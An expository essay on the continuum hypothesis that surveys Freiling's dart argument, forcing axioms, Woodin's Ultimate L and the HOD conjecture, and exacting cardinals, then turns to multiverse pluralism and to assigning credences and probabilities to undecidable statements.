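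Hausdorff did not count his own theorem as a real step towards CH, because the Borel sets are a vanishingly small part of all the sets of real numbers. Maddy points out a worse problem, that the proofs establish a property some uncountable sets lack. Felix Bernstein used the axiom of choice to construct an uncountable set with no perfect subset. He went through the perfect sets in a well-ordering and picked two unused points from each, putting one into a set B and keeping the other out. The same method produces an undetermined game. Every perfect set has a point outside B, so B contains none of them. B is as large as the real line, so it is not a counterexample to CH, but it shows that Cantor's method cannot prove CH for every set.

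Donald Martin noted that a definable set of intermediate size would refute CH, but showing that no definable set has an intermediate size would not prove it. CH can also be restricted to definable functions, because it is equivalent to the claim that no function maps the real numbers onto ℵ₂. In 1986 Foreman and Menachem Magidor began a program to show that large cardinals rule out any definable function of this kind. Woodin ended the program in December 1991 by showing that forcing can produce such a definable function, whatever large cardinals there are. Large cardinals do not imply that one exists either.

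### Gödel's reasons for doubt

By 1947 Gödel thought CH was probably false, because it has consequences that he found implausible. One is that some set with as many points as the whole line is "absolute zero", which is a very strong form of smallness. A set is absolute zero if, for any sequence of positive lengths, intervals of those lengths can cover it. Cantor's middle-thirds set has length 0 but is not absolute zero, because intervals that shrink fast enough cannot cover it.

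People replied that set theory has many strange consequences even without assuming CH, such as a continuous curve that fills a square. Gödel answered that such a curve only conflicts with geometrical intuitions, whereas his own examples were implausible for a different reason. But Martin wrote that some other experts found it hard to see why Gödel's examples were implausible at all.

Gödel later tried to turn his view into axioms. One function from whole numbers to whole numbers dominates another if its values are larger from some point on. Gödel's "square axiom" asserts that there are ℵ₁ functions such that every function is dominated by one of them. With similar axioms for larger sets, he hoped to limit the number of real numbers, apparently to ℵ₂. The attempt failed when one of the additional axioms turned out to imply CH. The square axiom also implies that there is an absolute zero set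 of size ℵ₁, a result Gödel is unlikely to have welcomed.

Cohen also leaned against CH, but he expected the continuum to be much larger than ℵ₂. He argued that ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on are built up step by step, whereas the power set axiom gives us all the real numbers at once, so no such process should reach the size of the continuum.

### Freiling's darts

*Axioms of symmetry* (Freiling, 1986) argues against CH with a thought experiment. Suppose f assigns a countable set of real numbers to each real number between 0 and 1. Two darts thrown at random at this interval land first at x and then at y. f(x) is already fixed when the second dart is thrown, and it has length 0 because it is countable, so y will almost certainly miss it. The order of the throws should not matter, so x will almost certainly miss f(y) too. There should therefore be numbers x and y where neither belongs to the set assigned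 to the other.

This principle is equivalent to the negation of CH. If CH is true, the numbers in the interval can be well-ordered so that each has only countably many predecessors. Let f(x) be the set containing x and its predecessors. Of any two numbers, one comes first and so belongs to the set assigned to the other, which violates the principle. Suppose instead that CH is false, and take any ℵ₁ numbers in the interval. The sets assigned to them contain at most ℵ₁ numbers altogether, so some y lies outside all of them. Since f(y) is countable, one of the original ℵ₁ numbers is not in f(y). That number and y are the pair the principle requires.

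The usual reply is that the argument assumes a probability that does not exist. Under CH, consider the points (x, y) of the unit square for which x comes before y in the well-ordering. For each y, only countably many x come before it, so they form a set of length 0. For each x, all but countably many y come after it, so they form a set of length 1. If the region had an area, we could calculate it by adding up slices in either direction, but one direction gives 0 and the other gives 1. So the region has no area, and the probability that x comes before y is undefined. Freiling anticipated this reply and described his principle as an almost physical intuition rather than a claim about measurable sets. But intuitions about symmetry are known to produce paradoxes when no consistent probability model lies behind them.

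The same intuition conflicts with the axiom of choice. If f may assign any set with fewer members than the real line, the dart argument seems equally convincing, but its conclusion implies that the real numbers have no well-ordering. Freiling acknowledges that some extensions of the intuition contradict choice, but disputes that they are natural. A contributor to *Throwing Darts, Time, and the Infinite* (2012), a mailing-list discussion, describes a version that is harder to dismiss. Let A be a set of the smallest possible size among those that do not have length 0, well-ordered so that each member has fewer predecessors than A has members. By the choice of A, the predecessors of each member form a set of length 0. If we throw darts at the interval and count only those that land in A, the paradox returns without assuming CH. One could object that A may have no well-defined length, but Freiling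 has already set aside such worries. The paradox therefore seems to come from a conflict between our intuitions about chance and well-orderings, rather than from CH.

### Forcing axioms

The proper forcing axiom, which implies PD, is one of a family called forcing axioms. Martin's Maximum, which Foreman, Magidor and Shelah published in 1988, is the strongest of the standard ones. It extends the proper forcing axiom to the widest class of forcings for which such an axiom can be consistent.

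These axioms make CH false, and the proof is simple. Given any ℵ₁ real numbers, Cohen's forcing can add one that differs from all of them, which amounts to meeting ℵ₁ requirements. By the axioms, the universe already contains a real number that meets these requirements, so the original ℵ₁ numbers were not all the real numbers. A harder argument shows that there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers.

Woodin reached the same answer through a different axiom, (∗), pronounced "star". It concerns H(ω₂), the collection of sets that have at most ℵ₁ members, whose members also have at most ℵ₁ members, and so on. CH is a statement about this collection. Roughly, under (∗), any statement of the form "for every set there is another set related to it in this way" is true of H(ω₂) if it could consistently be true of it, in a strong sense of "consistently".

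For about two decades, nobody knew how (∗) was related to Martin's Maximum, and they seemed to be rival ways of making the universe rich. In 2021 David Asperó and Ralf Schindler proved that a strengthened version, Martin's Maximum⁺⁺, implies (∗). This resembles the convergence on PD, where axioms with different motivations turned out to be connected, but (∗) and Martin's Maximum⁺⁺ are both meant to provide the same kind of richness.

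*What Model Companionship Can Say About the Continuum Problem* (Venturi and Viale, 2022) gives a more general argument for ℵ₂. An equation can have no solution in one algebraic structure but have one in a larger structure. For example, x² = 2 has no solution in the whole numbers but has one in the real numbers. An algebraically closed field, such as the complex numbers, contains a solution to every polynomial equation that has one in a larger field. The theory of such fields is the "model companion" of a simpler algebraic theory. Venturi and Viale show that set theory with large cardinals can also have model companions, and that ℵ₂ is the only size of the continuum that one of them can specify.

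The result depends on which notions one treats as basic, and other choices give model companions that do not decide CH. Even a set theory that includes CH can have a model companion that contains the negation of CH, so the companion describes an idealized structure and does not follow from the original axioms. Nobody thinks the whole numbers are defective because they lack a square root of 2, so someone who believes the continuum has size ℵ₂ still has to explain why the universe of sets should resemble a closed field.

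### Woodin's case against CH, and its mirror image

Around 2000 Woodin argued that CH is false, using Ω-logic, which is designed so that forcing doesn't change what follows from a theory. In Ω-logic, a statement follows from a theory if, in every forcing extension, it is true at every stage where the theory is true. Assuming enough Woodin cardinals and a conjecture about this logic, Woodin proved that some axiom settles every statement about H(ω₂) in Ω-logic, and that any such axiom implies that CH is false. Under these assumptions, a theory of H(ω₂) as stable as the theory of the projective sets under PD has to reject CH.

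Many such axioms exist, and they give different answers to other questions. Woodin preferred (∗) because it makes as many statements of a particular form true as possible.

But a similar argument supports CH. It concerns statements of the form "there is a set of real numbers such that ...", where the rest quantifies only over real numbers. Woodin proved in 1985 that, given suitable large cardinals, CH settles every statement of this form in Ω-logic. Up to equivalence, CH is also the only statement of this form that does so. Whether stability under forcing counts for or against CH therefore depends on whether one cares about these statements or about H(ω₂).

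The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges the case against CH somewhat stronger, because it covers everything about H(ω₂) and does not depend on a further conjecture that the full parallel requires. It also mentions the reply that, under (∗), the theory of H(ω₂) is interpretable in the theory of the countable sets, so the extra completeness may come from making H(ω₂) less complicated than one would expect.

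### Ultimate L

Woodin later changed his mind and began to look for an axiom that would imply CH. Set theorists had built models that resemble L, Gödel's constructible universe, but also contain measurable or larger cardinals. Each model provably excluded still stronger large cardinals, so none was a plausible candidate for the whole universe of sets.

In *Strong Axioms of Infinity and the search for V*, Woodin (2010) announced that this pattern should end at supercompact cardinals. If a model of the expected kind contains a supercompact cardinal in the expected way, it also inherits all the stronger large cardinals. Woodin called the hoped-for model the ultimate version of L. The axiom that this model is the whole universe, V = Ultimate L, would imply CH and prevent forcing from creating independent statements. Large cardinal axioms would then deal with vertical independence.

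Woodin wants such an axiom because believing that large cardinals are consistent seems to require a conception of a universe that contains them. If that conception cannot settle CH, it is unclear what it means to say that the cardinals exist. Woodin considered this acceptable only temporarily. One could instead base the belief in consistency on decades of experience with the axioms, but that would not explain why the experience has been so good.

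Elwes (2011) noted in *Ultimate L* that the program's main conjectures were still unproved, and they remain so. The program could also succeed mathematically without settling CH, because the ultimate model has several candidates and one variant would make CH false. Woodin hoped to choose between them by checking which one best reproduces, at a much higher level, the orderly theory of the real numbers under determinacy.

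### The HOD Conjecture

The Ultimate L program depends on how much of the universe one can define. A set is ordinal definable if some formula picks it out using only ordinals as parameters. HOD, the class of hereditarily ordinal definable sets, consists of the ordinal definable sets whose members, members of members, and so on are all ordinal definable too. It includes L but can be much larger, and unlike L it can contain all the traditional large cardinals.

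Woodin proved that if there is an extendible cardinal, which is larger than a supercompact one, then HOD is either very close to the universe or very far from it. An infinite size is called singular if it is the limit of a shorter sequence of smaller sizes, and regular otherwise. If HOD is close, then every singular size above the extendible cardinal is also singular in HOD, and the next larger size is the same in HOD as in the universe. If HOD is far, then it is badly inaccurate about every regular size above the extendible cardinal, each of which resembles a measurable cardinal in HOD.

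The HOD Conjecture is that ZFC with an extendible cardinal proves that HOD is close to V. HOD is close to V if and only if it contains a model of the general kind that Ultimate L should be. Refuting the HOD Conjecture would therefore remove the main reason to expect an Ultimate L.

The conjecture is that a certain proof exists, so if it is true, a computer search would eventually find that proof. Its negation is the checkable-instance statement that ZFC with an extendible cardinal and a distant HOD is consistent. Refuting the conjecture therefore requires assuming that some very strong theory is consistent, and the refutation will convince only those who believe that assumption.

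### Exacting cardinals

Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke (2024), in *Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture*, introduced a new kind of large cardinal that may lead to such a refutation. They avoid Kunen's refutation of Reinhardt's axiom by using a truth-preserving map defined on fewer sets. Recall that V₍λ₎ contains the sets formed before stage λ. A cardinal λ is exacting if, for every later stage ζ, there is a collection X such that:

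- X contains λ and every member of V₍λ₎, and the same statements about members of X are true in X as in V₍ζ₎.
- A truth-preserving map j from X to V₍ζ₎ leaves λ fixed but moves some ordinal below it.

An ultraexacting cardinal meets the further condition that X contains the part of j that acts on V₍λ₎.

An exacting cardinal λ is singular because it is the limit of the sequence κ, j(κ), j(j(κ)), ..., where κ is the first ordinal that j moves. If the limit were smaller than λ, j would contradict Kunen's theorem. Every ordinal from κ up to, but not including, λ is in this sequence or lies between two consecutive terms, so j moves it too.

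But λ is regular in HOD. Suppose HOD contained a sequence of length μ < λ that approaches λ. HOD has a definable well-ordering, so the first such sequence is definable from λ. Since j fixes λ, it also fixes this sequence. We can choose j to fix every ordinal up to μ as well. Then j fixes each term of the sequence, including terms above κ, which is impossible because j moves every ordinal between κ and λ.

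If an exacting cardinal exists, not every set is in HOD. If the exacting cardinal lies above an extendible cardinal, HOD is wrong about a singular size where a HOD close to the universe would be right, so HOD must be far from the universe. The HOD Conjecture is therefore false if an exacting cardinal above an extendible one is consistent with ZFC. Aguilera and colleagues show that weakened forms of the HOD and Ultimate L Conjectures would also be false in that case.

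Each of the two cardinals is consistent with ZFC if I0 is. I0 is an older axiom, among the strongest not known to contradict the axiom of choice. The combination is harder to justify, because the known proof that it is consistent starts from a version of Reinhardt's axiom without choice, and many people doubt that such a theory is consistent. Accepting each cardinal separately does not clearly justify accepting both, because exacting cardinals do not fit well into the usual pattern, where a stronger axiom absorbs a weaker one. For example, an ultraexacting cardinal alone is no stronger than I0, but one below a measurable cardinal implies that ZFC is consistent with I0 cardinals above every ordinal.

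### The results of 2025 and 2026

*Large Cardinals Beyond HOD* (Aguilera, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) measures the strength of the new cardinals. ZFC with an ultraexacting cardinal is consistent if and only if ZFC with I0 is. Exacting cardinals are weaker, and their strength lies strictly between that of two axioms called I3 and I2. I3 says that some V_λ has a truth-preserving map to itself. The order of the cardinals also matters. If I2 is consistent, then so is an exacting cardinal *below* an extendible one with HOD close to the universe, so this arrangement does not conflict with the HOD Conjecture.

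It is not known whether ZFC rules out an exacting cardinal above an extendible one. Lücke and Poveda (2026) tested the consequences of this arrangement in *The Effects of Forcing on Exacting and Ultraexacting Cardinals*. If there is an exacting cardinal above an extendible one, then some model of ZFC has exacting cardinals above every ordinal. They showed that I2 is enough to produce such a model, so this consequence gives no sign of a contradiction. They also proved that, if a weak form of the HOD Conjecture is true, no exacting cardinal is a limit of smaller exacting cardinals.

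Lévy and Solovay's theorem extends to exacting cardinals, so a forcing that is small compared with an exacting cardinal leaves it exacting. Such a forcing can change whether CH holds, so exacting cardinals do not decide CH directly, although they may undermine the program that would make CH true.

*The Contingent HOD Dichotomy* (Hamkins and Yao, 2026) gives a different way to separate universes that are close to HOD from those that are far from it. In the close case, the universe is a forcing extension of HOD, and further forcing can make every set ordinal definable. In the far case, no forcing can do so. Forcing never takes a universe from one case to the other, but it can change whether CH holds, so neither case settles CH.

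A universe that is close to HOD in this sense is also close in Woodin's, but the converse fails. Hamkins and Yao describe a universe that is close in Woodin's sense even though no forcing can make all its sets ordinal definable. Being far from HOD in their sense is therefore not enough to refute the HOD Conjecture. An exacting cardinal above an extendible one would make the universe far from HOD under both definitions. Hamkins and Yao leave open whether an ultraexacting cardinal *below* an extendible one would make it far from HOD under their definition.

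### Weighing criteria that disagree

The rule "maximize" can be used to argue both for and against CH. Many set theorists reject CH because it seems to limit how many real numbers there are. But at the point in the construction of the universe where the set of real numbers and ℵ₁ both already exist, leaving out a one-to-one correspondence between them also seems like a restriction if the next stage can consistently include one. Maddy reported in 1988 that senior members of a California group of set theorists preferred the first argument, while younger ones had some sympathy for the second. One cannot have both more real numbers and more correspondences, and the rule doesn't determine which to prefer.

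Judging axioms by their power to settle questions does not clearly favor accepting or rejecting CH. Sierpiński derived 82 propositions from CH, and Martin and Solovay observed that its negation was not known to decide any of them. But Martin's Axiom, a weaker forcing axiom compatible with the negation of CH, implies 79 of them in slightly modified form. It is fairer to compare CH with a strong axiom that contradicts it than with its negation alone, which gives mathematicians very little to work with.

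Rival axioms converge on PD, so it did not require a choice between criteria, but they do not converge on CH. Suppose someone assumes that CH has a truth value and has credence 0.3 in strong forcing axioms, which make CH false, and 0.3 in V = Ultimate L, which makes it true. Their credence in CH could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on how likely they think CH is if both views are false. Further theorems about how well each view works would not narrow this range unless they made one view more credible than the other.

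A refutation of the HOD Conjecture would lower credence in Ultimate L, and so weaken the most developed case for CH. A proof of the conjecture would remove an obstacle to that case but would not show that the universe of sets is as orderly as Ultimate L. Showing that would still require a reason to value a complete description of the universe over the richness that forcing axioms provide.

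## Does every undecidable statement have a truth value?

A credence of 0.3 or 0.7 in the continuum hypothesis (CH) makes sense only if CH is true or false. Realists about sets think it is, because they believe there is one universe of sets, which either contains a set of real numbers larger than the set of integers but smaller than the set of all reals, or does not. They can treat CH like any other unknown fact. Levy compares it to the claim that Cleopatra ate an even number of grapes. Nobody will ever find out whether she did, but hardly anyone infers that there is no fact about it, so the independence of CH does not show that it lacks a truth value. The comparison rebuts one argument against realism but does not show that realism is true. Everyone agrees on what it means to say that Cleopatra ate an even number of grapes, whereas critics of realism doubt that "every set of real numbers"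 has a definite meaning.

### The multiverse view

In *The set-theoretic multiverse*, Hamkins argues that there are many universes of sets, each as real as the realist's single universe. Forcing leads from any universe to one where the continuum hypothesis (CH) is true and to another where it is false, so Hamkins compares CH to a light switch. On this view, CH is no longer an open problem, because the answer is set theorists' detailed knowledge of how CH behaves across the universes and which other statements can hold alongside it or its negation.

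Someone who accepts the multiverse view can have a credence in CH only relative to a particular universe. They can't reinterpret that credence as the proportion of universes where CH is true, because every universe can be extended to some where CH is true and others where it is false, and nobody has a natural way to measure how many there are of each.

Hamkins also predicts that no new axiom will settle CH. The "dream solution" would be to find a principle that is obviously true of sets and then prove that it implies CH or its negation. But set theorists have worked for decades in universes where CH holds and universes where it fails, and have found nothing wrong with either kind. Hamkins thinks they will stop finding a principle obvious once they learn that it rules out one kind. Mathematicians familiar with sets that have no area responded this way to Freiling's argument about darts. Similarly,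 many mathematicians in other fields find it obvious that a larger set always has more subsets, but set theorists know universes where this fails. In *Is the dream solution to the continuum hypothesis attainable?* (2012), Hamkins writes that set theorists would continue to regard both kinds of universe as legitimate "come what may".

A realist can accept all the theorems behind this view, because one can describe a forcing extension from inside the original universe without assuming that the extension exists. Hamkins grants that this position is consistent, but he compares it to insisting that only Euclidean geometry is real and that other geometries are simulations within it. He also compares forcing extensions to the square root of −1, which mathematicians used as a convenient fiction before they accepted it. This second comparison is weaker than it looks, because pairs of real numbers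 reproduce the complex numbers exactly, so accepting complex numbers required no belief in anything new. Hamkins acknowledges that nothing inside a universe fully reproduces its forcing extensions.

According to Koellner, Gödel thought in 1939 that set theory probably splits into two systems over V = L, as geometry does over the parallel postulate. He later rejected the comparison. Cevik (2023), in *Hierarchical Multiverse of Sets*, says Gödel did so because geometry models physical space, while the meaning of set theory depends only on mathematical intuition. Cevik accepts many universes but ranks them by plausibility, so experience in universes where CH is true might count for more or less than experience in the others. Ranking them requires reasons, which would presumably be the same ones that realists give for and against CH.

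### If calculus had developed differently

Hamkins (2024), in *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, imagines a history in which mathematicians would have adopted CH long ago. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus using infinitely small quantities, but they never explained what these were. In Hamkins's history, they place these quantities in a second number system, the hyperreal numbers, which extends the real numbers and obeys the same laws, and they also say that every gap in the numbers contains further numbers. In reality, Abraham Robinson showed in the 1960s that calculus can be done rigorously with hyperreal numbers, and in 1973 Gödel said that some version of Robinson's theory would probably be "the analysis of the future".

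By the early twentieth century, mathematicians in this history would have wanted a description that only the hyperreal numbers satisfy, like the ones they had for the whole numbers and the real numbers. A natural choice is a field with two properties:

- It is real-closed, which means that it is ordered, every positive number has a square root, and every polynomial of odd degree has a root.
- It is countably saturated. If x₀, x₁, x₂, … is a rising sequence and every term is below every term of a falling sequence y₀, y₁, y₂, …, some number lies between the two sequences.

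If CH is true, all the smallest such fields are copies of one another. To match two of them, one can pair their members step by step, taking the next unpaired member from each field in turn. The new member falls in a gap among the members already paired, and if there are only countably many of those, saturation guarantees a partner in the corresponding gap of the other field. The smallest such fields have as many members as there are real numbers. Under CH that number is ℵ₁, so each step follows only countably many others and the matching succeeds. Alan Dow proved in 1984 that if CH is false, there are several different fields of this size. The uniqueness of the hyperreal numbers is therefore equivalent to CH, and Hamkins thinks these mathematicians would have added CH to their axioms to secure it.

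They could have avoided CH by describing the hyperreal numbers differently. Jean Esterle showed that ZFC alone proves that exactly one countably saturated real-closed field has a copy inside every other such field. Hamkins calls this a challenging counterpoint, but replies that without CH, other natural descriptions would pick out other fields, leaving it unclear which were the true hyperreal numbers.

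Hamkins takes the story as support for pluralism, since sensible mathematicians could have settled on different foundations. But people might have accepted CH and been wrong. Hamkins allows that realists may see the story as an argument that CH is true, because CH gives the best theory of infinitesimals. The story does more to weaken arguments that rely on what set theorists find natural. Hamkins expects that once mathematicians needed CH, they would have come to find it intuitive, perhaps because under CH the two basic ways of reaching an uncountable size, taking the next size up and taking all subsets, give the same size. If so, the fact that experts now find an axiom natural is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

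### Feferman's conjecture

Feferman doubted that CH is a definite problem because he thought the notion of an arbitrary set of real numbers is vague, not because he believed in many universes. To make this idea of definiteness precise, he proposed that classical logic is right for definite subject matter and intuitionistic logic for the rest. Classical logic includes the law of excluded middle, by which "φ or not φ" is true for every statement φ, while intuitionistic logic does not assume this law. One can then test whether φ is definite by checking whether a suitable theory proves "φ or not φ".

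Feferman's theory T treats every set as a definite totality. It has excluded middle for statements that quantify only over the members of given sets, but not for all statements about the whole universe. The real numbers form a set in T, but the sets of real numbers need not, because T has no power set axiom. Each level of projective determinacy (PD) quantifies only over real numbers, so it counts as definite whether or not T can settle it. Feferman conjectured that T does not prove "CH or not CH", and Rathjen proved this in *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories* (2014).

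In outline, Rathjen turns proofs in T into programs of a generalized kind, which can search through a universe L[A], built like Gödel's L except that definitions may refer to a set A of ordinals. A proof of "CH or not CH" would give a program that always outputs the correct alternative. We run this program in a universe L[C] where CH is false, and it outputs "not CH" after searching only an initial part of it. We then use forcing to find a set E, located beyond the part searched, such that CH is true in L[C ∪ E]. In this new universe the program runs exactly as before and outputs "not CH" again, which is now wrong. So T does not prove "CH or not CH".

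Rathjen leaves readers to draw their own conclusions about CH. The theorem shows that Feferman's position is stable, because someone can accept the real numbers as a definite totality without having to accept CH as a definite problem. But it gives a realist little reason to adopt that position. If we add to T the axiom that the sets of real numbers form a set, "CH or not CH" becomes provable immediately, and that axiom is what Feferman and the realist disagree about.

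### Does second-order logic settle the matter?

Realists have a well-known argument that CH must have a truth value. A theory is categorical if all its models are copies of one another. First-order theories such as PA and ZFC are not categorical. Second-order axioms can also quantify over all subsets of the domain, and Richard Dedekind proved that the second-order axioms for the whole numbers are categorical. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1930 that second-order ZFC is nearly categorical, in the sense that, given any two models, one is a copy of an initial part of the other. The models differ only in how far the stages continue. CH depends only on stages shortly after the first infinite one. All the models share those stages, so CH is either true in all of them or false in all of them.

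The usual objection is that this argument is circular. Zermelo's proof relies on the phrase "all subsets", which we have to interpret in some universe. Second-order ZFC implies CH in a universe where CH is true, and implies its negation in a forcing extension where CH is false. The argument shows that CH has a truth value if "all subsets" has a definite meaning, but the pluralist doubts that it does.

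Donald Martin's version avoids formal models and compares two concepts of set stage by stage. If they agree up to some stage, and each includes every possible subset, they agree at the next stage too. Hamkins replies that this comparison needs a background in which we can discuss both concepts together, and a pluralist need not accept that there is one. *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (2022), by Maddy and Jouko Väänänen, recommends judging each such argument by its author's purpose, since the same theorem can serve one purpose but not another. A realist can use Zermelo's theorem to explain how a few axioms describe the universe so well, but the theorem will not persuade someone who doubts that there is a single universe.

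The objection also applies to arithmetic. Dedekind's proof uses the notion of every set of whole numbers, and an arithmetical statement can be true in one model of ZFC and false in another. Hamkins accepts this consequence. He expects that someone will eventually find a way to change models of arithmetic as flexibly as forcing changes models of set theory, and that this will shake our confidence that the whole numbers have a unique structure.

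### Pluralism about arithmetic

Koellner argues that radical pluralism, the view that all consistent theories are equally legitimate, is hard even to state. Q is a very weak theory of addition and multiplication without induction. If Q is consistent, so is Q + ¬Con(Q), and a radical pluralist must call that theory legitimate too. But the reason for calling it legitimate is that Q is consistent, and the theory's extra axiom states that Q is inconsistent.

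Cheng thinks radical pluralists can avoid contradicting themselves by claiming only that a theory is legitimate if it is consistent, without asserting that any particular theory is consistent. Cheng still rejects the view because it gives no guidance on choosing between theories.

The escape avoids a contradiction, but it leaves the word "consistent" without a fixed meaning. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that PA is inconsistent, and hence that every theory containing PA is inconsistent, including itself. None of these theories is legitimate by that theory's arithmetic, but PA is legitimate by the arithmetic of PA + Con(PA). Pluralists who say that neither verdict is more correct have not said which theories they accept. If they say there is a fact about which theories are consistent, they concede that some statements undecidable in PA are true.

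The same constraint applies to formalists. They regard mathematics as the derivation of statements from axioms by rules, so in their view there is no fact about whether CH is true. They can believe that ZFC + V = L proves CH, and a computer can check the proof. But "ZFC does not prove CH" is a checkable-instance statement that implies ZFC is consistent, so ZFC cannot prove it unless ZFC is inconsistent. Formalists who conclude from Cohen's result that ZFC does not prove CH therefore believe an undecidable statement about the whole numbers.

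Lavinia Picollo and Daniel Waxman defend a milder pluralism, which Cheng distinguishes from the radical kind. They hold that conflicting arithmetical theories can all be true, each in its own language. A community that accepted PA + ¬Con(PA) might mean something different by "number" and "proof". There can still be a fact, stated in our language, about whether a computer will ever print a contradiction.

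Cheng's own view is about justification. Cheng thinks we have decisive reasons to accept arithmetical statements that ZFC proves, such as the Paris–Harrington principle about coloring finite sets, and strong reasons to accept those that require only the weaker large cardinal axioms. Friedman has found others that require huge cardinals, a stronger assumption than supercompact cardinals, and Cheng thinks nobody now has a decisive reason to accept these statements or their negations. In 2025 Friedman announced a statement explicitly in checkable-instance form that is unprovable in ZFC but provable with one of the weaker large cardinal axioms.

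Cheng infers that our conception of the whole numbers is less clear than people suppose, since it does not settle these statements. This inference seems hasty. As Levy points out, the intuition of a whole number was never supposed to provide all the facts about whole numbers. We learn most of them from proofs. If Friedman's statement is false, some particular number is a counterexample, and a computer could find it. The question of whether there is a counterexample can therefore be precise even if we lack good evidence about the answer.

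Koellner's argument does not affect pluralism about CH. ZFC + CH and ZFC + ¬CH prove the same arithmetical statements, so someone can accept definite facts about consistency and still deny that CH has a truth value. Koellner describes the dispute as a series of debates, one at each level of mathematics, and challenges pluralists to give a principled reason for accepting definite truth values up to one level and denying them beyond it.

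### Woodin's argument against the generic multiverse

Woodin has criticized a form of pluralism that uses forcing to determine which statements have truth values. The generic multiverse contains a starting universe and every universe one can reach from it by forcing or by undoing a forcing, in any number of steps. On this view, a statement is true if it holds in all these universes and false if it fails in all of them. Otherwise it has no truth value. Arithmetical statements therefore have truth values, but CH does not.

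Woodin considers statements of the form "every stage of the universe has property P". If there is a single universe, no early part of it contains enough information to determine which of these statements are true. One can use later stages to define truth for the early part, but by Tarski's theorem, that truth cannot be defined within the early part itself. Woodin showed that the generic multiverse is different if there are Woodin cardinals above every ordinal and the Ω Conjecture, an unproved claim about his Ω-logic, is true. A computer could then translate any question about whether such a statement is true throughout the multiverse into a question about sets no larger than the first Woodin cardinal.

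Woodin concludes that this view amounts to denying the higher infinite, because it reduces truth about the whole universe to truth about a small part of it. This is a serious problem for someone who wanted to keep large cardinals and give up only a definite truth value for CH. But a pluralist could reject the Ω Conjecture or accept the reduction. The argument also does not apply directly to Hamkins's multiverse, which contains many universes that forcing cannot reach.

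### What philosophers think

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked philosophers whether CH has a determinate truth value. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives these figures for the 478 who answered:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Accept or lean toward "determinate" | 37.66% |
| Accept or lean toward "indeterminate" | 28.66% |
| Other | 33.68% |

Another 632 skipped the question or said they were not familiar enough with it. Among those who chose a side, about 57% chose "determinate". The survey covered philosophers in general, so it is a poor guide to what specialists in set theory believe, but it shows that neither view is eccentric. In a separate question about the foundations of mathematics, about 6% of 600 respondents accepted or leaned toward formalism.

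### Credence when there may be no fact

Suppose someone finds both sides plausible and has credence 0.5 that CH has no truth value, 0.2 that it is true and 0.3 that it is false. If we read the last two as credences in CH and its negation, they add up to only 0.5. In standard probability theory they must add up to 1, because "CH or not CH" is a theorem of classical logic. One solution is to treat them instead as credences in "CH is determinately true" and "CH is determinately false", which can both be false. Another is to change the rules of probability. The philosopher Hartry Field has proposed rules that allow credences in an indeterminate statement and its negation to add up to less than 1.

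A person could instead report a credence in CH on the assumption that it has a truth value. Here that is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The difference affects the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if CH is true. The price is $0.40 if the buyer gets a refund when CH has no truth value, and $0.20 if not. Neither number is enough alone, because 0.4 leaves out the doubt about whether CH has a truth value, and 0.2 could be mistaken for confidence that CH is false.

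Different evidence bears on the two parts of this belief. A better argument for forcing axioms should lower the 0.4, but it need not change the credence that there is a fact. According to Cheng, Koellner thinks mathematicians might discover that pluralism is true by finding rival theories at the level of CH and no theoretical reason to prefer one. The present standoff between forcing axioms and Ultimate L is some evidence for pluralism, but it is weak because the mathematics is unfinished.

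The most cautious option is to believe only conditionals, such as "if every set is constructible, CH is true" and "if Martin's Maximum is true, there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers". These are theorems of ZFC, so realists, pluralists and formalists can all accept them. Since no arithmetical theorem depends on CH, this policy has no practical drawback. But it does not address the realist's question of which assumptions are true, and someone with credence 0.5 that this question has an answer has some reason to keep asking it.

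The same policy would be a mistake for checkable-instance statements. Suppose ZFC plus a huge cardinal axiom proves that a certain program never halts, and ZFC alone does not. Someone who believes only the conditional has no view about whether the program will halt, although there is almost certainly a fact about that. An ordinary credence between 0 and 1 is appropriate, with little or nothing set aside for the possibility that there is no fact.

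## How can probabilities be assigned to undecidable statements?

Someone with credences in several undecidable statements has to keep those credences consistent with each other and with everything the axioms prove. For example, V = L implies CH, so it makes no sense to be more confident of V = L than of CH. Logicians know what a fully consistent system of credences looks like, and they have proved that no computer can calculate one. Researchers have therefore designed methods that revise their probabilities as new theorems appear and become consistent only in the limit. These methods work well for theorems, but the probabilities they assign to undecidable statements depend on their starting assumptions.

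### Coherent assignments

Let T be a consistent theory such as PA or ZFC. A coherent assignment P gives every statement a probability between 0 and 1. Theorems of T get 1, statements that T proves equivalent get the same probability, and for all statements A and B,

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

If A is a theorem, then P(B) + P(not B) = 1, so no credence is left for the possibility that B has no truth value. It also follows that if T proves that A implies B, then P(B) is at least P(A).

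Haim Gaifman studied such assignments in 1964. We can think of each one as a way of drawing a completion of T at random. A completion is a consistent set of statements that includes all of T's theorems and, for every statement A, either A or its negation. Whatever method we use to draw the completion, the chance that it contains A is a coherent P(A).

Every coherent assignment arises from such a lottery. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves this for extensions of PA. We can see why by listing all the statements and picturing a tree that forks at each one, with one branch for the statement and one for its negation. We use the equation above to divide the probability that reaches each fork between its two branches. A branch that contradicts T gets probability zero, so all the probability ends up on paths that are completions of T.

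Coherence alone allows P(CH) to be any number from 0 to 1, because some completions of ZFC contain CH and others contain its negation.

### Why no computer can calculate one

If T includes PA, no program can calculate a coherent P to any desired accuracy. Suppose one could. At every fork in the tree, at least one branch gets half or more of the probability that reaches the fork, so by calculating accurately enough, the program could always find a branch with positive probability and follow it. It would then list a completion of T, which is a consistent theory that includes PA and leaves nothing undecided. By Rosser's version of Gödel's theorem, no program can list such a theory.

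A computer can still produce a sequence of guesses that converges to P(A). For example, a program can go through the statements in order, adding each one unless it has found a contradiction with those already added. If it finds a contradiction later, it goes back and corrects its choices. It corrects each choice only finitely many times, so the choices settle into a completion. This gives only the probabilities 0 and 1, but averaging several such processes that start from different assumptions can give others.

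Mercier and colleagues don't think a result that holds only in the limit is good enough. Statisticians also rely on such results, but they usually know how fast their estimates improve. Here, nobody can tell at any stage how far the current guess is from its final value.

### Gaifman's condition

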